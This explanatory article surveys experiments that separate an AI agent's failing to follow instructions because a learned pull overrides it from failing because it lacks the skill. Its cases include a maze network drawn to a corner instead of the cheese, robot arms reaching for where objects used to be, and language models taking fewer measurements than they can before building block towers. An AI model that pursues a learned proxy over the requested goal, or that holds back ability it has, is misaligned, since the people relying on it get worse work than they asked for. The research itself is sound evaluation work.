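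| Next action | "Put a heated mug on the side table" | "Heat a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| A step towards heating it | 14.6% | 77.6% |
| Putting it down | 63.8% | 2.5% |
| Anything else | 21.6% | 19.9% |

When the goal was shortened, nearly all the probability that left the placement went to the step that had to come first. The last row barely changes, so shortening the goal didn't make JEV more sensible in general.

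Reminders had much less effect. Liu and colleagues let the models continue from the same states with the full goal, and added the sentence "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements". Success rates changed by −2.8 to +5.2 points. They then added a worked example about heating a mug before putting it on a table. With both the hint and the example, Qwen3.8-27B, a general model queried in two ways, gained 12 points one way and 17 the other. JEV went from 19.0% to 24.1%, about six more successes in 116 attempts. Decider v1.2, the strongest of the six, fell from 89.7% to 85.3%.

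Liu and colleagues conclude that the models know the required step and that the easier subgoal draws them away from it, which would make the failures refusals. But the shorter goal removed a difficulty along with the conflict. A model told to "heat a mug" only has to connect heating with a microwave, while a model given the full goal also has to work out that putting down a cold mug makes no progress toward it.

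There is some evidence that JEV can't reliably work this out in advance. Liu and colleagues also had it score the steps of a recorded run in which an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. Without the later steps, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 out of 1 for usefulness and the trip to the microwave 0.23. Given the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.50. If JEV misjudges which step is useful, that planning error can explain its choice without a separate attraction to the easy subgoal. Qwen's gains from the worked example also suggest a planning error.

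In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems, including JEV, and one reasoning model. In each state, they asked the system for the next action and, separately, for facts such as what the agent was carrying and whether its last action had worked. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly, so misreading the situation seldom fully explained the errors.

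A model can know the facts and still act wrongly without being pulled toward another action. Li and colleagues tested this on generated states in which the facts alone determine the right action. Some models could read every fact from the history and could choose perfectly when given the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 points when they had to do both at once. A short program that worked out the action from the models' own factual answers was right at least 96% of the time. The models had both skills but couldn't combine them, and separate tests of each skill would miss this inability.

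In ALFWorld itself, telling JEV the next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it facts raised accuracy by at most 5. This agrees with the paired test that JEV wasn't choosing the right next step. It doesn't show whether the easy placement distracted JEV or JEV couldn't work out the order. A better control would keep the full goal but start the agent somewhere other than the side table. The order would matter just as much, but the agent could no longer satisfy the easier subgoal in a single action.

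The experiment also differs from an off-path probe in two ways. The competing subgoal is part of the request, so the models are choosing between two things the user asked for, and heating the mug is a prerequisite for the final goal. An agent devoted entirely to that goal, and able to plan for it, would therefore go to the microwave, whereas it would refuse an off-path subgoal.

### A key that opens nothing

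Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on one of two equally short routes in a grid. Nobody asked the language model to pick up the key, but it did so in 67.3% of runs. If it had no preference between the routes, it should have done so in about half. With roughly 100 runs, the 95% interval is about 58% to 77%, so the model favoured the route with the key.

The model may have preferred that route even without the key, perhaps because it tends to move right before it moves down. Counting how often it crossed the same square in the matching grid without a key could settle this. Arghal and colleagues instead report how much the paths in the two grids overlapped, which was about 66% on average. That figure may overstate the key's effect, because the model's moves vary from run to run and so two runs in the same grid would also differ.

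Even a real preference for the key would be weak evidence about refusal, because taking the key has no downside and doesn't conflict with reaching the goal. The model chose the best move slightly more often with the key present (76.0% against 74.3%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction comes from its general training on text, whereas the maze agent's attraction to the corner comes from reward in that same maze. In a test closer to an off-path probe, the key would be a few squares off the only short route, and the model would be told to leave it alone.

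### A rough two-by-two from the LIBERO results

None of these experiments tests the same subgoal in familiar and unfamiliar states, each with and without a competitor. The LIBERO results allow a rough version of this comparison. In the Goal group of LIBERO tasks, ten trained tasks share a single scene, so nine familiar tasks compete with the one in the instruction. In the other groups, each scene has only one trained task.

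In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on camera images alone, with no instructions. In the three groups with one task per scene, it succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, close to what the same design achieved with instructions. In the Goal group, where ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, about what picking a task at random would give. The same design achieved 97.4% with instructions.

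They explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory. If v is the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the scene is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is. When each scene has one task, the right side is zero, so a network can't learn to use the instruction from the training data. With ten equally common tasks in a scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

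The next table compares four sets of success rates from Fang and colleagues. The first column covers LIBERO's Spatial group, where each scene has one trained task, and the second covers the Goal group.

| Model | Trained task, no competitor | Trained task, nine competitors | New task, competitor removed | New task, competitor present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 97.9% | 14.4% | 1.1% |
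| π0 | 96.8% | 95.8% | 51.1% | 34.4% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54.4% | 24.4% |

Competition barely reduced the models' performance when they had practised the requested task in that scene. When they hadn't, they did much worse even without the competitor, and worse still with it. For π0 and π0.5, this looks like a mixture of inability and refusal, with refusals only for unfamiliar pairs of scene and instruction. The inequality suggests that where the models didn't need the instruction during training, it has little influence on the arm, so the arm does the practised task instead. Most of OpenVLA-OFT's failures are due to inability.

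The columns come from different scenes and tasks, so some of the gaps may reflect difficulty. The robot's training also differed between scenes. In the Goal scene, it had practised all ten tasks and none was its default, while in the LIBERO-CF scenes, all the practice had been on a single task. A robot may follow instructions perfectly when no task dominates its training and still fail when one does. To test this, someone would have to train a robot on two tasks in the same scene, one far more often than the other but both to a high standard, and then ask for the rarer one.

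## What if the conflict cannot be removed?

A tester can remove a gem from a maze or a can of Coke from a table, but some objectives don't involve a removable object. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find cheese, but it heads for the top-right corner, which every maze has. A robot's habit can also persist after the object that triggered it is gone, as when the arm closed its gripper where the mangosteen had been.

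Walling off the corner would not reliably remove the pull, because the agent has never seen such a maze and may head for the open square nearest the corner. The tester can instead try to weaken the pull inside the network or compare agents with different training. When neither is possible, the tester can estimate what the agent could have done by testing its skills one at a time.

### A network drawn to one corner

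In 2023, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for network 1, on a random open square of the top-right two-by-two area for network 2, and so on up to network 15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5. It has 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and no memory. At every step it receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves one square or stays put. It always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to each square.

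In the roughly 5,000 mazes described earlier, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a junction, and the cheese always lay outside the training area. The network still reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, so its preference for the corner is far from absolute. Networks 1 and 2, by contrast, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

Three distances predicted whether network 5 would get the cheese, with an accuracy of 82.4%. The network was less likely to get it if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the junction, or far from the junction in a straight line. Straight-line distance should not affect a planner that counts steps, so its effect here suggests that cheese attracts the network partly by being close in the picture.

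The team's first post on the network, also titled *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, describes two mazes. In one, the network makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In the other, it skips cheese farther from the corner, although the detour is only two squares. The difficulty of the walk can't explain the skipped cheese, since that detour was shorter. But the network may be worse at detecting cheese in places where it never appeared during training, which would be an inability.

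### Steering the network by editing it

About halfway through the network, the internal state consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each channel roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

To check this, they replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the junction changed in only 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, compared with 40% when it was somewhere else in the second maze. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carry a little other information too.

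They then took the cheese away and wrote a false location into the channels. In the simplest version, they changed one number in channel 55, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. It had not been retrained, so the edit relied on navigation skills it already had. Steering can therefore serve as a kind of competence check while the corner is still in place.

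To measure how well the steering worked, they used the probability that the network makes the right move at each step of the direct route to the target. For a route of t steps with probabilities p₁ to p_t, the score is the geometric mean:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all eleven channels edited. Putting real cheese on the target square gave even higher values. The network must therefore have other ways of locating cheese that the edits did not affect, so when it doesn't respond to an edit, the cause may be the edit itself.

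These scores are not success rates. If the probability were 0.647 at every step of a 20-step route, the network would complete the route without a mistake only about once in 6,000 attempts, although it could still arrive after correcting its mistakes. The average also does not distinguish refusal from inability. Suppose one agent makes the right move with probability 0.99 at 19 steps but only 0.01 at the junction, while another makes it with probability 0.79 at every step. Both score about 0.79, but the first almost always goes the wrong way at the junction, as an agent drawn to the corner would, while the second can go wrong at any step but would usually arrive eventually.

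### Why targets far from the corner route are harder

In 100 mazes, again with the cheese removed, Mini and colleagues found that steering worked less well for targets more steps away from the direct route between the start and the corner. Some of this decline is expected, because the unedited network already moves towards the corner and so scores well on targets along the way. They therefore divided each score by the unedited network's score for the same square. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit had some effect even far from that route.

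The score may decline because the corner still attracts the network. The corner remains after the cheese is removed, and each step into a side branch takes the network away from it. Alternatively, the network may navigate less well off the route to the corner, because it seldom left that route in training and never had to leave it for cheese. Both explanations predict that the score falls with each extra step into a branch.

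When Mini and colleagues copied in channel values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the network mostly went to the top right instead. This pattern seems to favour the explanation that the network is pulled toward the top right. But an agent that can't use a target at the bottom right may also fall back on the route it has practised most.

One way to reduce the conflict would be to weaken the network's pull toward the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues tried this by comparing the network's internal values in two versions of a maze, one with open floor reaching further into the top right. Adding the difference between the two sets of values made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so.

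A follow-up post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), had more success with channel 121, which is near the network's output. A high total in this channel makes the network go up. When the cheese was in the training area, this signal was almost always correct. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network still went up at 95% of the junctions with a strong signal, but the cheese lay that way at only 39% of them. At the rest, going up led to the corner.

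The post then set channel 121 to zero and compared the edited network with the original in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner.

| | Original found the cheese | Original did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited network found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited network did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The original network failed in 57.9% of the mazes, and zeroing a channel rescued 27% of those failures. The edit turned 157 failures into successes and 35 successes into failures, whereas random variation between runs would have produced about as many of each. Zeroing a channel gives the network no new information about the cheese, so the rescued failures look like refusals.

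However, a network that is less inclined to go up will drift along the bottom of the maze, and the cheese was at the bottom right, so the edited network may have found some of it by accident. Running the edited network in the same mazes without cheese, and counting how often it crosses the square where the cheese had been, would show how many rescues to discount. The 42.2% of mazes in which both versions failed remain unexplained. The pull may have survived the edit, since several other channels also push the network up or to the right, or the network may have been unable to find its way.

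### Comparing networks with different training

The 15 networks differ only in where they found cheese, but comparing them does not settle the question. Langosco and colleagues reported that success in fully random mazes improved as the training area grew, although the networks kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. The improvement could have come from either of two changes, because a larger area gives the network practice in more of the maze and also weakens the link between reward and the corner.

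Mini and colleagues looked briefly at networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. All 13 were less likely to get cheese farther from the corner, and the effect did not clearly shrink as the training area grew. They warn against relying on the size of these effects, so the result shows only that the pattern isn't unique to network 5.

Two further comparisons would separate the explanations. In the first, one network would train on a fixed number of episodes with cheese anywhere, and a second would train on the same episodes plus many more with cheese near the corner. Both would get the same practice in remote branches, so if the second network reached remote cheese less often, the extra reward near the corner must have drawn it away. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* already has a suitable environment, a newer version of the cheese maze that puts the cheese on a random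 square with a chosen probability and in one corner otherwise.

The second comparison would keep the cheese near the corner but start the network on random squares. The network would then become familiar with every branch without earning a reward for leaving the corner route. If remote targets became easier to reach, unfamiliarity with the squares was part of the problem. The test would be imperfect because the network would practise walking out of branches but not into them.

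Both comparisons should use real cheese, because channel 55 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another and equivalent edits would be hard to make. They should also include several networks for each kind of training, since two networks trained the same way can turn out differently.

### Testing the skills one at a time

If nobody can train new agents, the tester can measure the agent's ability in each skill a subgoal requires, predict how well it should do on the subgoal, and compare that prediction with its actual performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues do this for language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Their goal-directedness score, introduced earlier, is (actual − baseline) / (achievable − baseline). Runs of the full task give the actual performance, and random choices give the baseline. The tester has to estimate the achievable performance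 from separate tests of the skills involved.

In the simplest task, a model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To test measuring separately, another task only requires the model to report the height of one block.

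Everitt and colleagues then simulate a builder that makes full use of this skill. They take the true heights from a tower task, add errors drawn at random from the model's measuring results, and pick the two blocks that now look tallest. The achievable performance is the average true height of these towers over 10,000 simulations.

Some invented numbers show how the score behaves. With blocks of 9, 8.5, 7 and 6 cm, the best tower is 17.5 cm tall and a random one averages 15.25 cm. A model that reads each block once will rank the 7 cm block above the 8.5 cm block about 9% of the time. With five readings of each, this happens about 0.1% of the time. If the model takes only one reading of each block, its towers will average about 17.3 cm. If it takes many readings when measuring is its whole task, the achievable height is close to 17.5 cm. Then

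goal-directedness ≈ (17.3 − 15.25) / (17.5 − 15.25) ≈ 0.91.

That looks as if the model used nearly all of its ability, but it measured far less carefully than it could have. Counting the readings can therefore reveal a lapse that barely affects the score.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of similar height from five blocks. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built the towers anyway, with a poor result.

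Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, the same model had to build the tallest two-block tower from four blocks. It measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best possible tower. A builder doesn't need the exact height of a block that is obviously too short. But most models did not arrange the blocks optimally, so efficiency doesn't generally justify taking fewer readings.

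Conversation length was not the main reason the Gemini models struggled with the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did do worse in some of the longer conversations. Everitt and colleagues tested whether length makes models worse at everything by leading them through the steps one by one in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the full task themselves.

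A habit of finishing quickly may compete with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and complete tasks promptly. A tester can't remove this habit by changing the test environment, just as nobody can remove the corner from the maze.

A tester can try to counteract it with encouragement. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the tower task, or told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement reduced it, especially with five blocks. The encouragement contained no advice about measuring, so the improvement probably came from ability that the model had left unused. Even so, the encouraged model performed far below the level predicted from its separate test results. It may have had a habit that encouragement doesn't overcome, or the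 prediction may have been too high.

### When separate skills give the wrong answer

The prediction depends on having found the right subtasks. If the full task also requires an untested skill, such as working out the order of the steps, a model that lacks this skill will seem to be holding back. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach to the block tasks, but in the two-tower tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

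The simulation also treats the skills as independent, because it draws each error separately. But an agent that enters the side branch at an odd angle, or with fewer steps left, may do worse there than when tested on the branch alone.

Finally, the calculation assumes that combining the skills adds no difficulty. Some of the fast language systems that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested had both of the skills they needed but couldn't combine them. Their goal-directedness score would have been low even if they had used each skill as fully as they could. Leading a model through the steps, as Everitt and colleagues did, checks for the effect of a long conversation but not for difficulty in combining skills, because the tester combines them for the model.

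All three mistakes make an inability look like a refusal. The opposite error can occur if the agent also holds back in the separate tests, because the prediction is then too low and the agent seems to be doing its best. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task demands less persistence than a large one, and the drop in readings suggests that this held for the blocks.

The maze agent is harder to test because it is drawn to the corner during the separate tests too. The tester can therefore test each skill in a layout where heading for the target also takes the agent toward the corner. The tester can check whether the agent can walk the side branch by building a passage of the same shape that leads to the corner. To check whether it can follow coordinates, the tester can offer two equally short routes to the corner and set a target on one of them.

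Suppose the agent walks such passages in 95% of trials, makes the required turn in 98%, and follows the coordinates in 90%. If the skills are independent, it should reach the side-branch square in 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 84% of trials. If it arrives in 20%, and a randomly moving agent arrives in 5%, the score is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.84 − 0.05) ≈ 0.19. This is strong evidence of refusal, unless the agent can follow coordinates only on routes to the corner. That is a serious possibility, because training never rewarded it for following them anywhere else.

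### Estimating skill and tendency together

A conflict that can't be removed may still vary in strength. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use this variation to estimate a model's propensity, or what it tends to do, on the same footing as what it can do.

One of their examples is a system that prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. By varying the amounts, a tester can measure the strength of the preference without removing the red pot.

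For a capability, more is always better. A propensity can be harmful in either direction, so they give each question an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A system with propensity θ answers correctly with probability

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The parameter *a* sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and is larger for narrow bands. *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Without an upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to a standard model of capability.

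For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second is worth the most on average, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the band for this question between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the basic steepness set to 1, the formula gives a success rate of 100% for a system at −1, about 54% at 1 and about 17% at 2.

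Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated propensities from easy questions, so that lack of skill would cause few errors. They also used prompts to push language models towards either extreme of a propensity, in seven steps. Most models shifted as instructed, but Llama 3.2 still tended not to answer beyond its knowledge, even when the prompts pushed it the other way. They suggest that it either lacked the skill to follow the prompts or resisted them, so the method itself raises the question of refusal or inability again.

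They then trained a classifier to predict which of 360 questions each model would answer correctly. Half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a tendency to answer anyway would cause errors. With ratings of each question's demands on 18 capabilities, the classifier's accuracy score averaged about 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a rating of how much that tendency matters for each question raised the average to about 0.69.

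On six benchmarks not designed around propensities, adding the ratings improved predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models. The ratings made no significant difference when the classifier had already trained on questions from the same benchmarks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that capabilities and propensities together predict behaviour better than either alone. The gains are small, but the researchers expect larger ones for agents that carry out long tasks.

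The ratings are rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conformity and the need for power. One language model wrote more than 8,000 questions, each with an intended band, and another rated them without seeing that band. The intended and rated bands had the same two limits for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. None of the 28 propensities describes a pull towards a corner, so anyone testing a maze agent would have to design a scale for that.

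In the maze, the earlier product q × r suggests how to do it. Lengthening the side branch should lower r, the chance that the agent arrives once it sets out, and strengthening the agent's tendency to go to the corner should lower q, the share of runs in which the instruction determines the route. The tester has to vary branch length and this tendency separately, which random mazes don't do. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, for example, two of the distances had a correlation of 0.886.

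The tester also needs a change that affects how strongly the corner attracts the agent. For network 5, the distance from the junction to the corner poorly predicted its choice, so moving the junction might do nothing. Opening a path into the extreme top-right square did increase the attraction. A tester could run the same mazes with that path open and closed, without changing the route to the subgoal. If the agent reaches the subgoal less often when the path is open, at least some of its failures are refusals.

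## Can the network's internals show whether an ability is missing or overridden?

A robot arm told to pick up the butter may close its gripper where the butter stood during training, even though the butter is now in plain view somewhere else. A tester can't remove this conflict by changing the scene, because the word "butter" in the instruction triggers the habit of reaching for the old position. Deleting the word would also remove the request. But the word influences the arm through more than one path in the network, and a tester can block one path at a time.

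*Seeing Is Not Reaching* used such blocks to choose between three explanations. The network may have lost the ability to work out where the named object now is. It may work out the location but not use it. Or it may use the location, but a stronger habit elsewhere in the network directs the arm to the old place. The first would be an inability and the third a refusal. The second also points to an inability, because the arm would miss the object even without the habit.

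### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

The main subject was the robot model π0.5. Like most language models, it is a transformer, which splits its input into small pieces called tokens. Each camera picture becomes 256 tokens, one for each patch of the picture. The instruction becomes a handful more, and ten tokens stand for the robot's next ten movements. In every layer, each token collects information from the others through attention. Token i gives each token j that it can read a weight,

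w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where the score s_ij measures how relevant token j is to token i. The weights add up to 1, and token i takes in a mixture of the other tokens' contents in those proportions. Tokens have no other way of exchanging information.

The instruction can therefore reach the action tokens by two routes. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction's words. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the words first, so the patches that show the butter can encode that butter is the requested object, and the action tokens then attend to those patches. The direct route can link the words to a memorised position without using the image.

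Masking blocks a route through the network without changing the picture or the instruction. It sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the ability is missing, masking should produce a different pattern than if the ability is overridden.

| Explanation | Attention from the object's name | Image route blocked | Direct route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Does not follow the moved object | No change in correct reaches | No change |
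| Present but unused | Follows it | No change | No change |
| Used but overridden | Follows it | Fewer correct reaches | More correct reaches |

A simpler test would change the instruction and see whether the movements change. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) corrupted the instructions given to π0.5 and another robot model and traced the effects through the part of the network that produces movements. They caution that this shows whether and where language influences an action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly. For example, if the word "butter" in the instruction sends the arm to where the butter used to be, language is still influencing the action.

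### Opposite effects in one model, none in the other

The experimenters used five simulated tasks in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. They swapped the positions of the requested item and another item, ran each task 40 times and recorded where the gripper first closed. In two tasks, the swap put the requested item in a spot where training on other tasks had often sent the arm, so a correct grasp there could still come from habit. The strict count of correct reaches excludes those grasps. The table gives the results for π0.5 and its predecessor, π0, out of 200 runs each.

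| Route blocked | π0.5: correct reaches | π0.5: closed at old place | π0.5: tasks completed | π0: correct reaches | π0: closed at old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 | 0 | 197 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 5 | 0 | 126 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 | 0 | 198 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 | 2 | 128 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the correct reaches, which shows that π0.5 had made some use of the object's new position. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the correct reaches and raised the number of completed tasks, which include those in the two groups that the strict count leaves out, from 15 to 81. With both routes blocked, only 4 correct reaches remained, so the extra ones depended on the image route and not on random arm movement. A repeat with 250 runs per condition gave the same pattern: 35 correct reaches with no block, none with the image route blocked and 71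 with the direct route blocked.

A further experiment tested what the direct route carries by giving the action tokens a different instruction from the image tokens. When both routes carried the ordinary instruction for alphabet soup, the gripper first closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 runs. When the action tokens received an instruction for another object, this fell to 9, and correct reaches rose from 21 to 41. In the orange juice task, the image tokens received no instruction. The gripper went to another object's old place in all 50 runs when the action tokens received that object's instruction, compared with 30 when they received none. The direct route therefore carries something close to "go where this object used to be".

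The evidence suggests that π0 lost the ability. Averaged over nine moved objects, the name tokens in π0.5 attended to the named object 6.4 times as much as to an average part of the picture, compared with 0.8 times in π0. The vision-language model from which both were built does attend to moved objects, and π0 lost this during more general robot training, before its training on these tasks. Replacing the object's name with another changed the image tokens showing the two named objects 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the picture in π0.5, but only about half as much as the rest in π0.

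π0 lacks a link between a name and a new position. It had not lost the ability to reach and grasp, since it still reached the right object in all 200 runs when nothing had moved. The conclusion that the link is missing is less secure than the one about π0.5, where the increase from 29 to 64 is positive evidence that something was holding back an ability. For π0, the evidence is that several attempts to find the ability failed, and the information could still exist in a form that neither the attention measurements nor the blocks revealed.

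### The other 136 runs

With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still failed to make a counted reach in 136 of 200 runs. In 40 of these, the gripper closed on the requested object, but the reach wasn't counted because it was in one of the two tasks that the strict count excludes. Of the other 96, 61 ended at the object's old location and 35 ended somewhere else.

The block raised correct reaches from 43 to 104, counting every grasp of the right object. That is a net gain of 61 from 157 failures, so roughly 39% of them look like refusals that this block alone could remove. The rest could be refusals or inabilities.

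Blocking the instruction tokens may not remove all of the habit. The image tokens also contain information from the instruction, so they may still steer the arm towards an old location, as may the layout of the scene. The block could also remove useful guidance, because the instruction tokens contain information from the image, which may include where the object is now.

Other failures probably occur because π0.5 lacks the ability. When the robot was asked for barbecue sauce, attention from the name was little stronger on the sauce than on other objects, and neither weakening the direct route nor strengthening the image route increased the number of correct reaches. The same network can therefore fail to find one object because its ability is overridden, as with the soup, and another because the ability is missing, as with the barbecue sauce.

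### Does masking just break the network?

Blocking attention puts the network in a condition that didn't occur in training. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so a token that can't read the instruction takes in more of everything else. The network may then fail for reasons other than the missing information.

This objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the fall from 29 to 0. In the original scenes, where nothing had moved, blocking the image route lowered correct reaches from 250 to 213 of 250, so the block itself does some harm. The same proportional harm would have left about 30 of the 35 reaches in the repeated test with moved objects, but none remained. Disturbing the network might do more harm in unfamiliar scenes, though, so this comparison doesn't rule out the objection.

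The rise from 29 to 64 is much harder to explain as damage. Random damage seldom makes a network better at a task, and with the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes. It completed the task in 196 of them, as many as without the block. The instruction-swapping experiment is also evidence against damage, because it gave the action tokens a real instruction to read instead of a gap. The arm avoided the soup's old place as often when they read another object's instruction as when they read nothing.

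The experimenters also checked that the blocks removed what they were meant to. With the masking code running but no route blocked, the model produced exactly the same movements as the released version. Changing the contents of the instruction tokens altered the movements in every run without the block, but had no effect when the direct route was blocked. These checks show that the block is complete, but not that it is harmless.

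*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a mask's effect depends on which connection it blocks. Blocking the action tokens' access to the instruction lowered π0.5's success rate on trained tasks by only 1.3 percentage points, while blocking their access to the images lowered it by 95.9. But blocking all the text tokens, which also include a start marker and a line break, lowered success on long tasks from 93.5% to 39.0%. Although those two extra tokens contain no words from the instruction, they may have stored information from it. Alternatively, the network may rely on their presence, in which case some of the drop would be the kind of damage the objection describes.

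Activation patching, which Mini and colleagues used to check the maze network's cheese channels, leaves no gap because it replaces some of the network's internal values, or activations, with those from another run. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) used it on scenes containing two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The researchers ran π0.5 with "pick up the banana", then copied the image tokens' activations into a run with "pick up the apple". Both runs used identical pictures, so these activations could differ only because of the instructions. The copied activations turned the predicted movement towards the banana.

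Swann and colleagues also used scenes with the two objects swapped, to separate the effect of an object's identity from that of its position. Suppose the target is a banana on the left in the donor run and an apple on the left in the receiving run. Copying the target's position should change nothing, while copying its identity should send the arm to the right. When they replaced everything that the action module reads at a given layer, the movement shifted by at most about 2% of the distance between the two paths, whereas the same operation had large effects when the targets were in different positions. This suggests that the information reaching the action module is mostly about where to go. The result supports an image route that carries a target's position, but the tests cover only the first moment of each run and 13 pairs of objects in two positions. They also found position information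 in the text tokens, which is another reason not to treat the direct route as pure habit.

Patching has produced a related result in models that answer questions about pictures. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared runs on a normal picture, such as a yellow banana, with runs on a picture that contradicts what the model has learned, such as a blue banana. Copying only the text tokens' activations changed at most 2% of answers in nine models. In three larger models, copying only the image tokens' activations had the same effect as copying everything. The paper attributes the errors to how the models resolve the conflict between the picture and what they have learned, not to a failure to perceive the picture.

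### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

The two blocks also suggest a remedy. π0.5 creates its movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten small steps. At each step, it predicts a velocity v, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. Pathway-separated guidance, the method that *Seeing Is Not Reaching* introduces, also computes v with each route blocked and takes the differences:

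image effect = v − v(image route blocked)

direct effect = v − v(direct route blocked)

new velocity = v + 5 × image effect − direct effect.

For this purpose, the image block is narrower than in the diagnostic test and only stops the main camera's image tokens from reading object names.

Suppose the arm moves along a line, towards the butter when its velocity is positive and towards the butter's old place when it is negative. The normal velocity is −0.4. It becomes −0.6 with the image route blocked and 0.1 with the direct route blocked, so the image effect is 0.2 and the direct effect is −0.5. Adding five times the image effect and subtracting the direct effect gives a new velocity of −0.4 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1. Blocking the direct route alone would have given only 0.1, a slow movement towards the butter.

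The method doesn't change the network's weights or require the object's location. On all ten grocery tasks with moved objects, with 50 runs of each, it raised correct reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The experimenters chose the multiplier of 5 on development tasks that overlapped with the test. On the runs that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with those development tasks, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, so the gain is real but may be smaller than the one measured across all runs.

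The results differ greatly between objects. π0.5 never reached the moved milk in 50 runs without guidance, but reached it in 46 with guidance. Correct reaches for the orange juice rose from 28% to 100%, yet the robot completed only 14% of those tasks, so most of its remaining failures came after the reach. The barbecue sauce stayed at zero. Guidance did almost nothing for π0, which reached the right object in 6 of 500 runs and completed no tasks. The method seems to work where the network already connects the name with the object, as the override explanation predicts.

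Strengthening the whole instruction is less effective, because it strengthens the habit too. Counterfactual action guidance, the remedy Fang and colleagues proposed, amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. On the same ten tasks, it left the success rate almost unchanged, at 16.4%. For the alphabet soup, the robot reached correctly 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

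Distance also limits the method. In another set of scenes, where objects had moved more than 30 centimetres, guidance raised correct reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing the image effect with a push in the object's true direction raised the figure to 81%, so many of the misses under guidance came from a weak or wrong signal about the target. Even with the true direction, the robot completed only 18% of the tasks.

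### Information that a probe can read

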